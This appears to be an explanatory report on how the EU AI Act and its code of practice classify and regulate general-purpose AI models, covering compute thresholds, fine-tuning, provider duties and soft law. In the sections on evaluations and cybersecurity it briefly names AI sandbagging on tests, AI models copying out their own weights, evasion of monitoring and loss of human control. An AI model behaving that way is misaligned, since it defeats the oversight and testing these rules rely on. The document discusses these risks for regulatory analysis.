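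In its notice, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model presents systemic risk. Benchmark results are the obvious evidence, and forecasts are acceptable if the model does not exist yet. Safety measures will not help the provider's case, because the Commission considers that the risks of a model with safeguards still need managing.

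A provider's chances of avoiding the systemic-risk classification depend partly on when it notifies, because the Commission does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level while the most advanced models keep improving. If the American company had trained its model with outdated methods and notified in December 2026, it could argue that the model was far behind the frontier despite using 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission would also consider how far that figure exceeds the threshold. The systemic-risk duties would apply until the company received a decision in its favor, and it would have to notify again if the facts later changed substantially.

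The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, which needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, measured capabilities, access to tools and number of users. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation, and after six months it can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. If a provider should have notified the Commission and did not, its duties instead date from when the model met the condition, and it can be fined.

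Under the wording of Article 51, a model with high-impact capabilities carries systemic risk whatever its compute, so a very efficient model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be covered without any designation. But according to the guidelines, only the compute threshold and certain large modifications currently trigger the duty to notify the Commission. The provider of such an efficient model could therefore owe the full set of duties without the Commission having been notified that the model exists.

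### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

Most European companies that work with these models adapt somebody else's. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said that small modifications should not burden these companies with a provider's full duties. The guidelines therefore treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This indicator applies only to companies other than the original developer, because the developer's further training counts as part of the same model.

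The threshold is a third of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.2 × 10²⁵. By the same formula, a company that retrains all the parameters of the imaginary model would need more than five trillion tokens to pass it. Companies that cannot learn or estimate the original compute must use a substitute threshold, which for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

| Tokens used for fine-tuning | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original | Does the company become a provider? |
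|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.007% | No |
| 2 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 13% | Only if it cannot learn or estimate the original compute |
| 6 trillion | 1.44 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes |

The middle row is odd because the same modification has different legal results depending on what the original developer discloses. A company planning a very large modification should therefore ask for the original model's figure first. If the company becomes a provider, its documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. But because the original was a systemic-risk model, the Act presumes the new version is one too, and the company must notify the Commission.

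The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking. The rule is weakest on safety, because a company might remove a model's safeguards with very little fine-tuning and so change its systemic risk considerably. This company would appear not to be a provider under the compute threshold, but would appear to be one under the underlying test, which is whether the modification significantly changes systemic risk. Since the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could rely on the underlying test, though the company could reasonably complain that it had followed the published figure.

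### ESM3, a model of proteins

ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. A user supplies part of this information and the model fills in the rest, which allows researchers to design new proteins. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through an API with safety filters.

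In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the Act ought to cover models like ESM3 but in practice does not. They divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They based these subjective ratings on the model's documentation, not on experiments, and they acknowledge that other researchers doubt whether today's biological tools add much real-world risk.

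The legal argument is stronger. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the inputs and outputs that matter for systemic risk, so the legislators evidently had such models in mind. But the Commission can designate only a general-purpose model, and it is unclear under the Act whether a model that performs many different tasks within protein science has "significant generality". The guidelines use language, images and video as the indicator of generality, and list models of "physical systems" among their examples of what is out of scope. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines offer no clear way to cover ESM3.

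That conclusion goes a little too far, because the guidelines' exception for general models that miss the indicator is such a route. In an earlier question-and-answer document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission also accepted that a single-modality model can be general if the modality is flexible enough. It is not obvious whether proteins are such a modality. The Commission could argue that they are, and EvolutionaryScale could reply that predicting structures and designing sequences are one narrow kind of work, comparable to filling in damaged images, which the guidelines also treat as narrow.

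The paper's compute figure also needs correcting. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest version, ten times the general-purpose indicator. But the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens they report for it imply only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the higher figure probably belongs to the largest version. If so, the smallest version, which is the one anyone can download, meets neither the compute nor the language part of the indicator, and the case for covering it depends entirely on its capabilities.

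The quickest of the paper's four remedies is for the Commission to interpret "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under Article 51. EvolutionaryScale could challenge that in court and cite the Commission's own examples against it. The Commission could make the designation easier to defend by revising the guidelines first, which it can do alone. Amending the Act so that a model no longer has to be general-purpose to be classified as posing systemic risk would be the most secure solution but the slowest. The fourth remedy is to use other laws, for instance by adding biological models to the EU's export control list, but export controls would not address misuse inside the EU.

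### Compute thresholds and better algorithms

The thresholds miss ESM3 because of what it produces, and they may increasingly miss ordinary language models because developers need less compute to make them. Researchers can statistically separate the contributions of software and compute by comparing models' capabilities with the compute used to train them, as in Epoch AI's *Capabilities index*. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would have taken about 3 × 10²³ two years later.

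Developers' own figures support this. In March 2025, the blogger Willison (2025) quoted the writer Ethan Mollick as saying Anthropic had told him that its model Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future ones would be much bigger. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had still taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish said that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that many recent gains had come from algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had also used less pretraining compute than its predecessor (Transformer, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

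This evidence counts much more strongly against a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which some American laws use, than against the European threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish said that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026 and that the lower threshold could bring more Claude models under regulation, so at least some of them were probably trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. But Anthropic has not published a figure for each model, and "less than 10²⁶" could include a frontier model below 10²⁵. If efficiency keeps improving, frontier models below 10²⁵ will become common.

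The obvious substitutes have problems too. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomed the data but objected that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet their scores on a capability index rose from 130 to 140, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A limit on loss would also have applied to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

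The EU's measure counts compute used in reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so it avoids that mistake. Kaplan would rather combine capability benchmarks with direct tests, such as whether a model can evade monitoring. That would track danger more closely, but a company can run those tests only on a model that exists, while it can calculate compute from a training plan. A sensible regulator would keep compute as the early warning and use capability tests to find the models it misses.

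### The power to change the thresholds

The Commission can revise the 10²³ indicator and the one-third rule on its own, because both are in its guidelines. The 10²⁵ presumption is in the Act, but Article 51(3) lets the Commission adjust it by delegated act and add benchmarks and other indicators, to keep the thresholds current as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission could therefore adopt something close to Kaplan's combination without a new law.

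It is less clear whether to raise or lower the threshold. If the aim is to single out the few most advanced models, growing training budgets are a reason to raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, though that would bring more notifications from companies whose models are unremarkable. A new benchmark would avoid some of this trade-off, and could also close the notification gap for efficient models if meeting it triggered the presumption.

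The Commission does not appear to have used the power by early December 2026. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria. The AI Omnibus also seems to have left the classification of models unchanged, since Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no changes to it.

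## What the EU AI Act requires of model providers

The imaginary American company with the 400-billion-parameter model provides a systemic-risk model, so it must meet every obligation in the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Article 53 requires all providers to prepare technical documentation, give information to downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires companies based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, report incidents, and maintain cybersecurity.

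The articles are brief, and most of the detail is in the voluntary code of practice of July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. A provider that does not must show "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. Article 53 grants a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume a company complies, only to companies that follow European harmonised standards. CSET describes the code as also bringing a "presumption of conformity", but the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The imaginary company signs it anyway, because otherwise it would have to design its own methods and defend each one.

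### Documentation for regulators and customers

The technical documentation covers how the company trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. Annex XI, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists the minimum contents, which apply "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published by the European Commission, turns them into a form with tick boxes showing who may see each item. The AI Office can ask for the model's size to at least two significant figures, which here is 4.0 × 10¹¹ parameters. National authorities and downstream providers get only a range, here 100 to 500 billion.

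The company gives the AI Office information from this form only on request. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and it may ask only for strictly necessary items. National authorities must request information through the AI Office. The company has to keep the form current and retain old versions until ten years after the model's release.

Energy use is one of the harder entries. A company that doesn't know how much energy the training took must estimate the amount. According to the European Commission, a signatory that lacks critical information about its hardware or compute records what is missing, and the AI Office then makes its own estimate.

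Signatories give downstream providers the items marked for them without being asked. Downstream providers can also request any other information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits or to meet their own duties under the Act, and a signatory normally has 14 days to answer. For example, a Spanish firm building a recruitment tool might need to know how the model handles CVs in Catalan. The signatory may still protect its trade secrets. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing any of this documentation.

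### Copyright and the training summary

EU copyright law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. Providers must explain in their copyright policies how they find and respect these reservations.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the five measures in the code's copyright chapter. The company must write a copyright policy and make someone responsible for it. Its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, must not get around technical barriers such as paywalls and must avoid listed piracy sites. They must also obey robots.txt, a file that states what crawlers may not fetch from a website. The last two measures deal with what happens after training. According to the law firm BCLP, one covers safeguards against infringing outputs, backed by a ban on infringing uses in the model's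 terms, and the other covers a contact point where copyright holders can complain.

Kyrychenko and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, the Commission had still not published the list of piracy sites, and that the chapter does not specify what a company must do with the data when a complaint is justified. The second gap is more serious because deleting a book from a dataset does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

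The training summary is the only one of the four Article 53 documents that providers must publish. It must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The law firm Slaughter and May says the provider must post it on its website and on all the model's public distribution channels by the time it places the model on the EU market. The template requires less detail about licensed data. The Commission calls the template a minimum and in places encourages providers to disclose more.

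### The authorised representative

Before the American company releases its model, it must appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate. Under Article 54, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the representative must check that the company has drawn up its documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and supply it to the AI Office on a reasoned request. The AI Office can deal with the representative instead of the company.

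If the representative has reason to think the company is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. The AI Office can therefore get a warning from someone who has seen the documents. But the company chooses the representative, and a representative that wants to keep its client has little reason to look hard for violations.

### Notification and the safety framework

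Suppose the company in the example approves the training plan for its first systemic-risk model on 1 February 2027 and opens its chatbot to people in the EU on 1 September. The Act sets the first deadline below, and the code sets the others.

| Latest date | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Notify the Commission, two weeks after learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP |
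| 15 March 2027 | Approve its safety framework, four weeks after notifying |
| 22 March 2027 | Give the AI Office the unredacted framework, five business days after approving it |
| 1 September 2027 | Finish the full risk assessment and deliver the Model Report, by the day of release |
| 1 March 2028 | Update the Model Report, if this is still one of its most capable models |
| 1 September 2028 | Review the framework, 12 months after release |

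The safety framework describes how the company will assess and control systemic risks. In it, the company must state the level of risk it will accept, the safeguards it will add as the model becomes more capable, and when it expects to build a model that needs them. The framework also sets "trigger points" for quick tests during development, such as a certain amount of training compute or a new group of users. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full list of contents.

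The framework must also name the people responsible. A company can meet this requirement by assigning one executive to monitor risk management, provided this person does not also run research or product development. A board committee would then oversee the whole process.

### Evaluating the model and judging its risks

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The code combines these two duties into one process. Every signatory has to assess four risks:

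- the model could help somebody carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or cause an accident
- people could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model
- the model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks
- the model could manipulate large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how harm might occur, gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

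For the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company adds a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. It may go ahead only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable.

For cyberattacks, for example, the company's framework might define the second tier as the ability to break into a simulated corporate network in at least 50 of 100 attempts. With a safety margin of ten, the company would treat the tier as reached at 40. If its own team tested a version of the model without safeguards and got 31 successes, the result would be well below 40.

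The code also generally requires independent outside evaluators. They may not depend on the company financially, and the company must give them enough access, information, computing power and time. The code treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. Testers must be at least as skilled at getting results from the model as the attackers in the scenario, because a poorly run test makes a model look safer than it is. They must also guard against the model underperforming when it detects a test.

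The outside team has better software for running the model over many steps and gets 44 successes, so the model has reached the second tier. The company must apply the safeguards its framework prescribes for that tier and then repeat the assessment. It blocks hacking tasks for everyone except vetted security firms. When testers try to get past the block, they complete 3 of 100 break-ins, and the company judges the remaining risk acceptable.

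A company may do without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the lack of outside evaluation as an added uncertainty. It may also do without them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model, which must score at least as well as the new model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The reference model can predate the code, even if it never went through this process, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. Comparison with such a model is a weak basis for calling the new one safe, but a company can hardly use this exemption for a frontier model, because the older model must score at least as well.

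### Cybersecurity

Article 55 also requires adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the code, the company states which attackers its defences must withstand. These must include a criminal or other non-state group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company must also plan for insiders, including its own staff and AI models that might copy out their own weights.

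Under the code, the company keeps a register of every copy of the weights, encrypts them in storage and transit, and checks at least every six months who has access. It screens employees who could reach the weights and runs models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). It can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same purpose. The code's minimum list of threat actors does not name hostile states, so the company has to decide whether they are among the "other expected threat actors" it must defend against. For a model that is valuable to foreign intelligence services, this decision could greatly affect the cost of security.

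These security commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. A company may therefore stop protecting an older model to this standard once somebody releases the weights of a more capable one.

### The Model Report

The Model Report is the company's case for releasing the model. It explains why the risks are acceptable, what would make that conclusion wrong, and who made the decision. It includes the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can see examples of the model's behaviour. It also includes the model's standing instructions, the company's development plans for the next six months and, if confidentiality rules allow, the outside evaluators' reports.

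The AI Office must have access to the report by 1 September, but the company can release the model without waiting for a reply. The code allows the full report to arrive as late as 22 September, 15 business days after release, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has received an interim version. The company therefore makes the release decision itself, and the AI Office scrutinises it afterwards.

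The company must update the report whenever it has reason to think its case no longer holds. If it decides to add tools in November 2027 that materially change what the model can do, it must complete a new assessment before customers get them.

### Monitoring and incidents after release

From September the company must monitor how people use the model. It might collect complaints, pay people who find flaws, search forums for signs of misuse, or analyse usage records in ways that protect privacy. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

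Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines for the first report, counted from the day the provider learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
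| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The same deadlines apply if a company only suspects the connection "with reasonable likelihood". Suppose it learns on 10 January 2028 that criminals probably used its model to break into a hospital's network. It must report by 15 January, or by 12 January if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations and those operations count as critical infrastructure. The first report describes the harm, the chain of events and the response, and the company can add the root cause later. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

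The hospital case also shows that the law itself is somewhat unclear. The European Commission interprets the duty as covering serious breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". This could mean only attacks on the company, in which case a break-in elsewhere would count only because of its consequences, such as a patient's death. The code's wording is broader, and a signatory would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading.

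Providers do not have to file a separate report on a near miss. But if the criminals had failed, the company would still have had to consider whether the attempt undermined its Model Report.

### What the provider decides for itself

Neither the Act nor the code sets an acceptable level of risk. The imaginary company set its second tier at 50 break-ins out of 100. If it had chosen 80, the same test results would have required no new safeguards. Two companies with identical models could therefore reach opposite decisions and both argue that they had followed the code.

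The company also chooses the tests, the size of the safety margin, the safeguards and, within limits, the outside evaluators. The code often requires measures that are "appropriate" or "state of the art". It defines state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what providers of systemic-risk models accept as best, so the standard starts from the industry's own practices.

In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt warn that so much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little human supervision. They also find that relatively little of the Act addresses malicious misuse, whereas the code requires extensive measures against it. The code therefore requires more work from companies than the Act does, but lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

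That freedom makes sense because nobody yet knows how to convert a test score into a reliable probability of disaster, and a number fixed in 2025 might already look wrong. The code also makes the freedom harder to abuse by requiring companies to commit in advance. The imaginary company had to give the AI Office its framework in March, months before the outside evaluators got 44 successes. It could still raise the tier from 50 to 80 afterwards, but the code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. An official could see from the changelog that the company had raised the tier after the test, but a company that set a lax tier at the start would have no such change to record.

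### Models released before August 2025

Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of later models get no transition period.

Outsiders cannot determine which deadline applies from a product's release date alone, because the European Commission counts a developer's further training as part of the same model. If a developer released a model in June 2025, trained it further and sold the result under a new name in November 2026, the developer could still have until August 2027 to comply for the new product. Whether two products share an original training run is often a trade secret. The rule spares companies from redoing their paperwork for every small update, but it lets them postpone compliance for products that customers reasonably regard as new.

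### How well providers have complied

Training summaries offer the clearest public evidence of compliance, because anyone can compare them with the template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for scoring the summaries and reports an exhaustive search for them. The search had found five summaries by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began.

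Many more public summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August, and the group's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 by early December. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer on the list in August, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had been added by December.

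The quality of the summaries is much less impressive. The researchers grade each one from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for usefulness. Of the 64 they had graded by December, 27 received a D+ or worse for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. The seven top grades for usefulness went to models from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI. None of these is a frontier developer, and some may have less to fear from describing their data, but their summaries show that a provider can complete the template well.

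The August review explains the low grades. The template has a place for the web domains a company crawled, but the researchers found no provider that had named the specific sites. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which of its dated versions they had used. Some did not identify their crawlers. A newspaper reading such a summary could not tell whether a company had used its articles, or which crawler to block. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

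A poor grade is the researchers' opinion, not a finding that a provider broke the law. "Sufficiently detailed" is a loose standard, and no court has interpreted it. But a provider that leaves blank a part of the template meant for specific information can't easily defend the omission as a matter of interpretation.

The count of missing summaries is weaker evidence. In December, the AI Accountability Lab listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary and lacked one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in what it calls a preliminary analysis. Some of these models may come from training runs with a deadline of August 2027, and others may share a summary with a closely related model. The count was up from 20 in August, but the lab had said that it planned to start counting closely related models separately, so the increase does not necessarily mean that compliance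 got worse.

Safety frameworks and Model Reports are harder for outsiders to judge because the full versions go to the AI Office. Under the code, signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial and security information. Readers can check whether a published framework defines measurable tiers or whether a published report describes any safeguards. But if the public version mentions no outside evaluation, the assessment may not have included one, or the company may have left it out of the summary. The AI Office can check the full report to find out which.

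## How regulators fill in the EU AI Act with guidance and codes

The duties on model providers depend on phrases such as "sufficiently detailed" and "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", most of which the legislators left undefined. The Commission can clarify what these phrases mean in practice through several kinds of document, ranging from an answer on its website to a binding regulation.

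| Instrument | Who writes it | Time | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAQ | The AI Office | As needed | None beyond showing the office's view |
| Guidelines | The Commission | About 12 weeks from consultation to publication in 2025 | Not binding on providers |
| Template for the training summary | The AI Office | Ready nine days before the duty began | Providers must follow it, because Article 53 refers to it |
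| Code of practice | Independent experts, in a process the AI Office runs | About a year | Voluntary, but helps a signatory show compliance |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Late for high-risk systems | Voluntary, but brings a presumption of conformity |
| Implementing act | The Commission, with a committee of member states | Varies | Binding |
| Delegated act | The Commission | Up to six months for objections, after drafting | Binding, and can change certain details of the Act |
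| Amendment | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Eight months for the AI Omnibus | Binding, and can change anything in the Act |

Under the one-third rule, a company can strip a model of its safeguards with very little fine-tuning and still appear not to be a provider. If the AI Office wanted to close this gap, it could publish an FAQ entry within days, but a company could reply that the formal guidelines suggest otherwise. Revised guidelines would take a few months and carry more weight, though a court could still disagree with them. A delegated act would bind everyone, but the Commission's delegated powers over models cover matters such as the systemic-risk thresholds, not the definition of a provider. Only Parliament and the Council could settle the question definitively, by amending the Act, and they could then change other parts of it too.

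Parliament and the Council have the least control over the quickest instruments. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, either can block a delegated act within three months of receiving it or extend that period by another three. Neither votes on guidelines or FAQs, although these can contain important policy. For example, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office said in a 2026 FAQ that it had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and would use its formal powers when these fell short.

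Regulators can still draw on outside expertise when they use these quicker instruments. For its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission consulted the public for a month, showed a version to the member states, and took advice from a pool of experts assembled by its in-house research service. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the consultation draft proposed a compute threshold of 10²² FLOP for general-purpose models. The final threshold was ten times higher. The Commission explained that several of the smaller models it had examined came from academic groups and research non-profits, and so did not represent the models the Act should cover. The reference model with 3.8 billion parameters would have exceeded the draft threshold but falls below the final one.

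### How the code of practice was made

*Article 56* of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice, set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. If there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules through an implementing act, so companies that disliked the drafts could not count on delay to avoid rules.

Drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice began in July 2024, led by 13 independent experts appointed by the AI Office. They chaired four working groups and consulted in three rounds. The European Commission says more than 1,400 people and organisations took part, including companies, academics, civil society groups, copyright holders and member states. The experts received over 1,600 written submissions and held 40 workshops. Participants could comment on the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)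 until 30 March. The final version arrived on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties it was meant to explain took effect.

Verdict reported that the chief executives of companies including Airbus and BNP Paribas urged Brussels to pause the Act because they thought unclear rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. The lobbying continued until model providers' duties began, on schedule.

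The Commission found the code adequate on 1 August 2025, three weeks after receiving it and one day before the duties began. This means the code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. According to Digital Policy Alert, the AI Board, which represents the member states, was to make its own assessment, and the code would remain subject to monitoring and possible adaptation. The Board also confirmed that the code was adequate.

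The Omnibus slightly changed how future codes will be assessed. Article 56 originally required the AI Office and the Board, which represents the member states, to assess codes together. Now the Commission makes the assessment and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, so the member states have an advisory role. This could matter soon, because the AI Office has to review the code at least every two years.

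### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that the first list of signatories included some 26 companies. The European Commission's current list is shorter, with 21 signatories to the whole code. They include most of the leading Western developers, such as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and much smaller firms.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the code for "overreach", TechInformed reported. That chapter is by far the most demanding, so the choice is surprising if xAI objected to the amount of work. xAI must show in another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

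TechInformed also found no Chinese companies on the first list, and no large Chinese developer is on the current one. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have still published training summaries, which suggests they accept at least some of the Act's duties but do not want to join the code.

Signatories also have a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which is meant to ensure that the code is applied consistently. The taskforce lets them regularly discuss with their regulator what the code means in practice. Companies that refused to sign presumably have to work that out without these discussions.

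### What a signature is worth

The main benefit of signing the code is a simpler relationship with the regulator. The Commission promises in its guidelines that for signatories it "will focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence to the code", in a passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute. The AI Office can ask a signatory whether it took the measures in the code, while a company that has not signed first has to explain its own methods and why they are good enough.

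For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and did not accuse them of breaking the Act. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

However, following the code does not create a presumption of conformity. Lawyers could once argue about this, but the legislators now say so explicitly in the preamble to the Omnibus, which describes codes as having "limited legal effect". Only following a harmonised standard creates the presumption, and under recital 117 of the original AI Act, the AI Office must first find the standard suitable.

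In a dispute, following a harmonised standard would protect a provider more than following the code. Suppose criminals use a model in a serious cyberattack, and the Commission comes to believe that the provider's tests were too weak for Article 55. A provider that had followed the code could point out that the Commission had called the code adequate. This would be strong evidence, but the Commission could still find that the provider had broken the Act. If the provider had followed a suitable harmonised standard, the Commission would have to presume that the provider had complied, and could find a breach only by rebutting that presumption.

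A signatory that falls short of the code does not automatically break the law. The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act or obstructing its requests, but not for falling short of the code alone. Still, a company that publicly commits to a measure and then skips it will have trouble arguing that it did something equally good instead.

### How "lifecycle" changed its meaning

Both the guidelines and the code use the phrase "entire model lifecycle". In the Act's preamble, the legislators expected providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks continuously, taking appropriate measures throughout the lifecycle. The preamble does not specify when a lifecycle begins or when a modified model becomes a new one.

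The European Commission's guidelines answer both questions broadly. The lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds a model's general abilities, and includes anything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. If the imaginary American company starts its run in March 2027 and opens its chatbot in September, its duty to assess risks covers the six months before any customer uses the model.

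This reading also saves the company work. If it later quantises the model, storing the weights less precisely so that the model costs less to run, it has to update its existing documents but doesn't have to document a second model from scratch.

The guidelines and the code make "continuously" a less demanding requirement. The guidelines allow providers to combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. Under the code, signatories choose trigger points for quick tests during development, finish a full assessment by the day of release, and monitor the model afterwards. A company that set a trigger at each doubling of training compute might test its model only a few times before training ends.

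So the guidelines lengthened the period the duty covers, and the code lightened the duty within that period. Both steps are reasonable, since nobody can run a full set of evaluations every day. But they considerably changed what a provider has to do, and neither Parliament nor the Council voted on them.

### Objections to soft law

Lawyers call documents like these soft law because they shape behaviour without creating legal duties. Critics object that soft law lets an industry write its own rules. Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen lent this objection some support when she recommended the code to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", as IAPP reported. The code's definition of the state of the art also supports the objection, because it starts from what providers accept as best practice.

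Defenders of the code can answer the objection that industry wrote it by noting that independent experts drafted it and that copyright holders and civil society groups took part. Meta's refusal to sign is further evidence, because a company would be unlikely to reject a text that industry had written for itself. Regulators also need the companies' knowledge, since few outsiders have ever tested a frontier model without its safeguards. The objection is stronger against the parts of the code that leave decisions to each provider, above all the acceptable level of risk, because there each company sets its own rule.

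Courts may also reject the guidance. The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that spends heavily to follow the Commission's reading could learn years later that the Act required less, or something else. The Commission replies that guidance at least tells companies what their enforcer thinks, and that they would have nothing to work from if they had to wait for judgments. This argument is persuasive for a company that must make compliance decisions soon.

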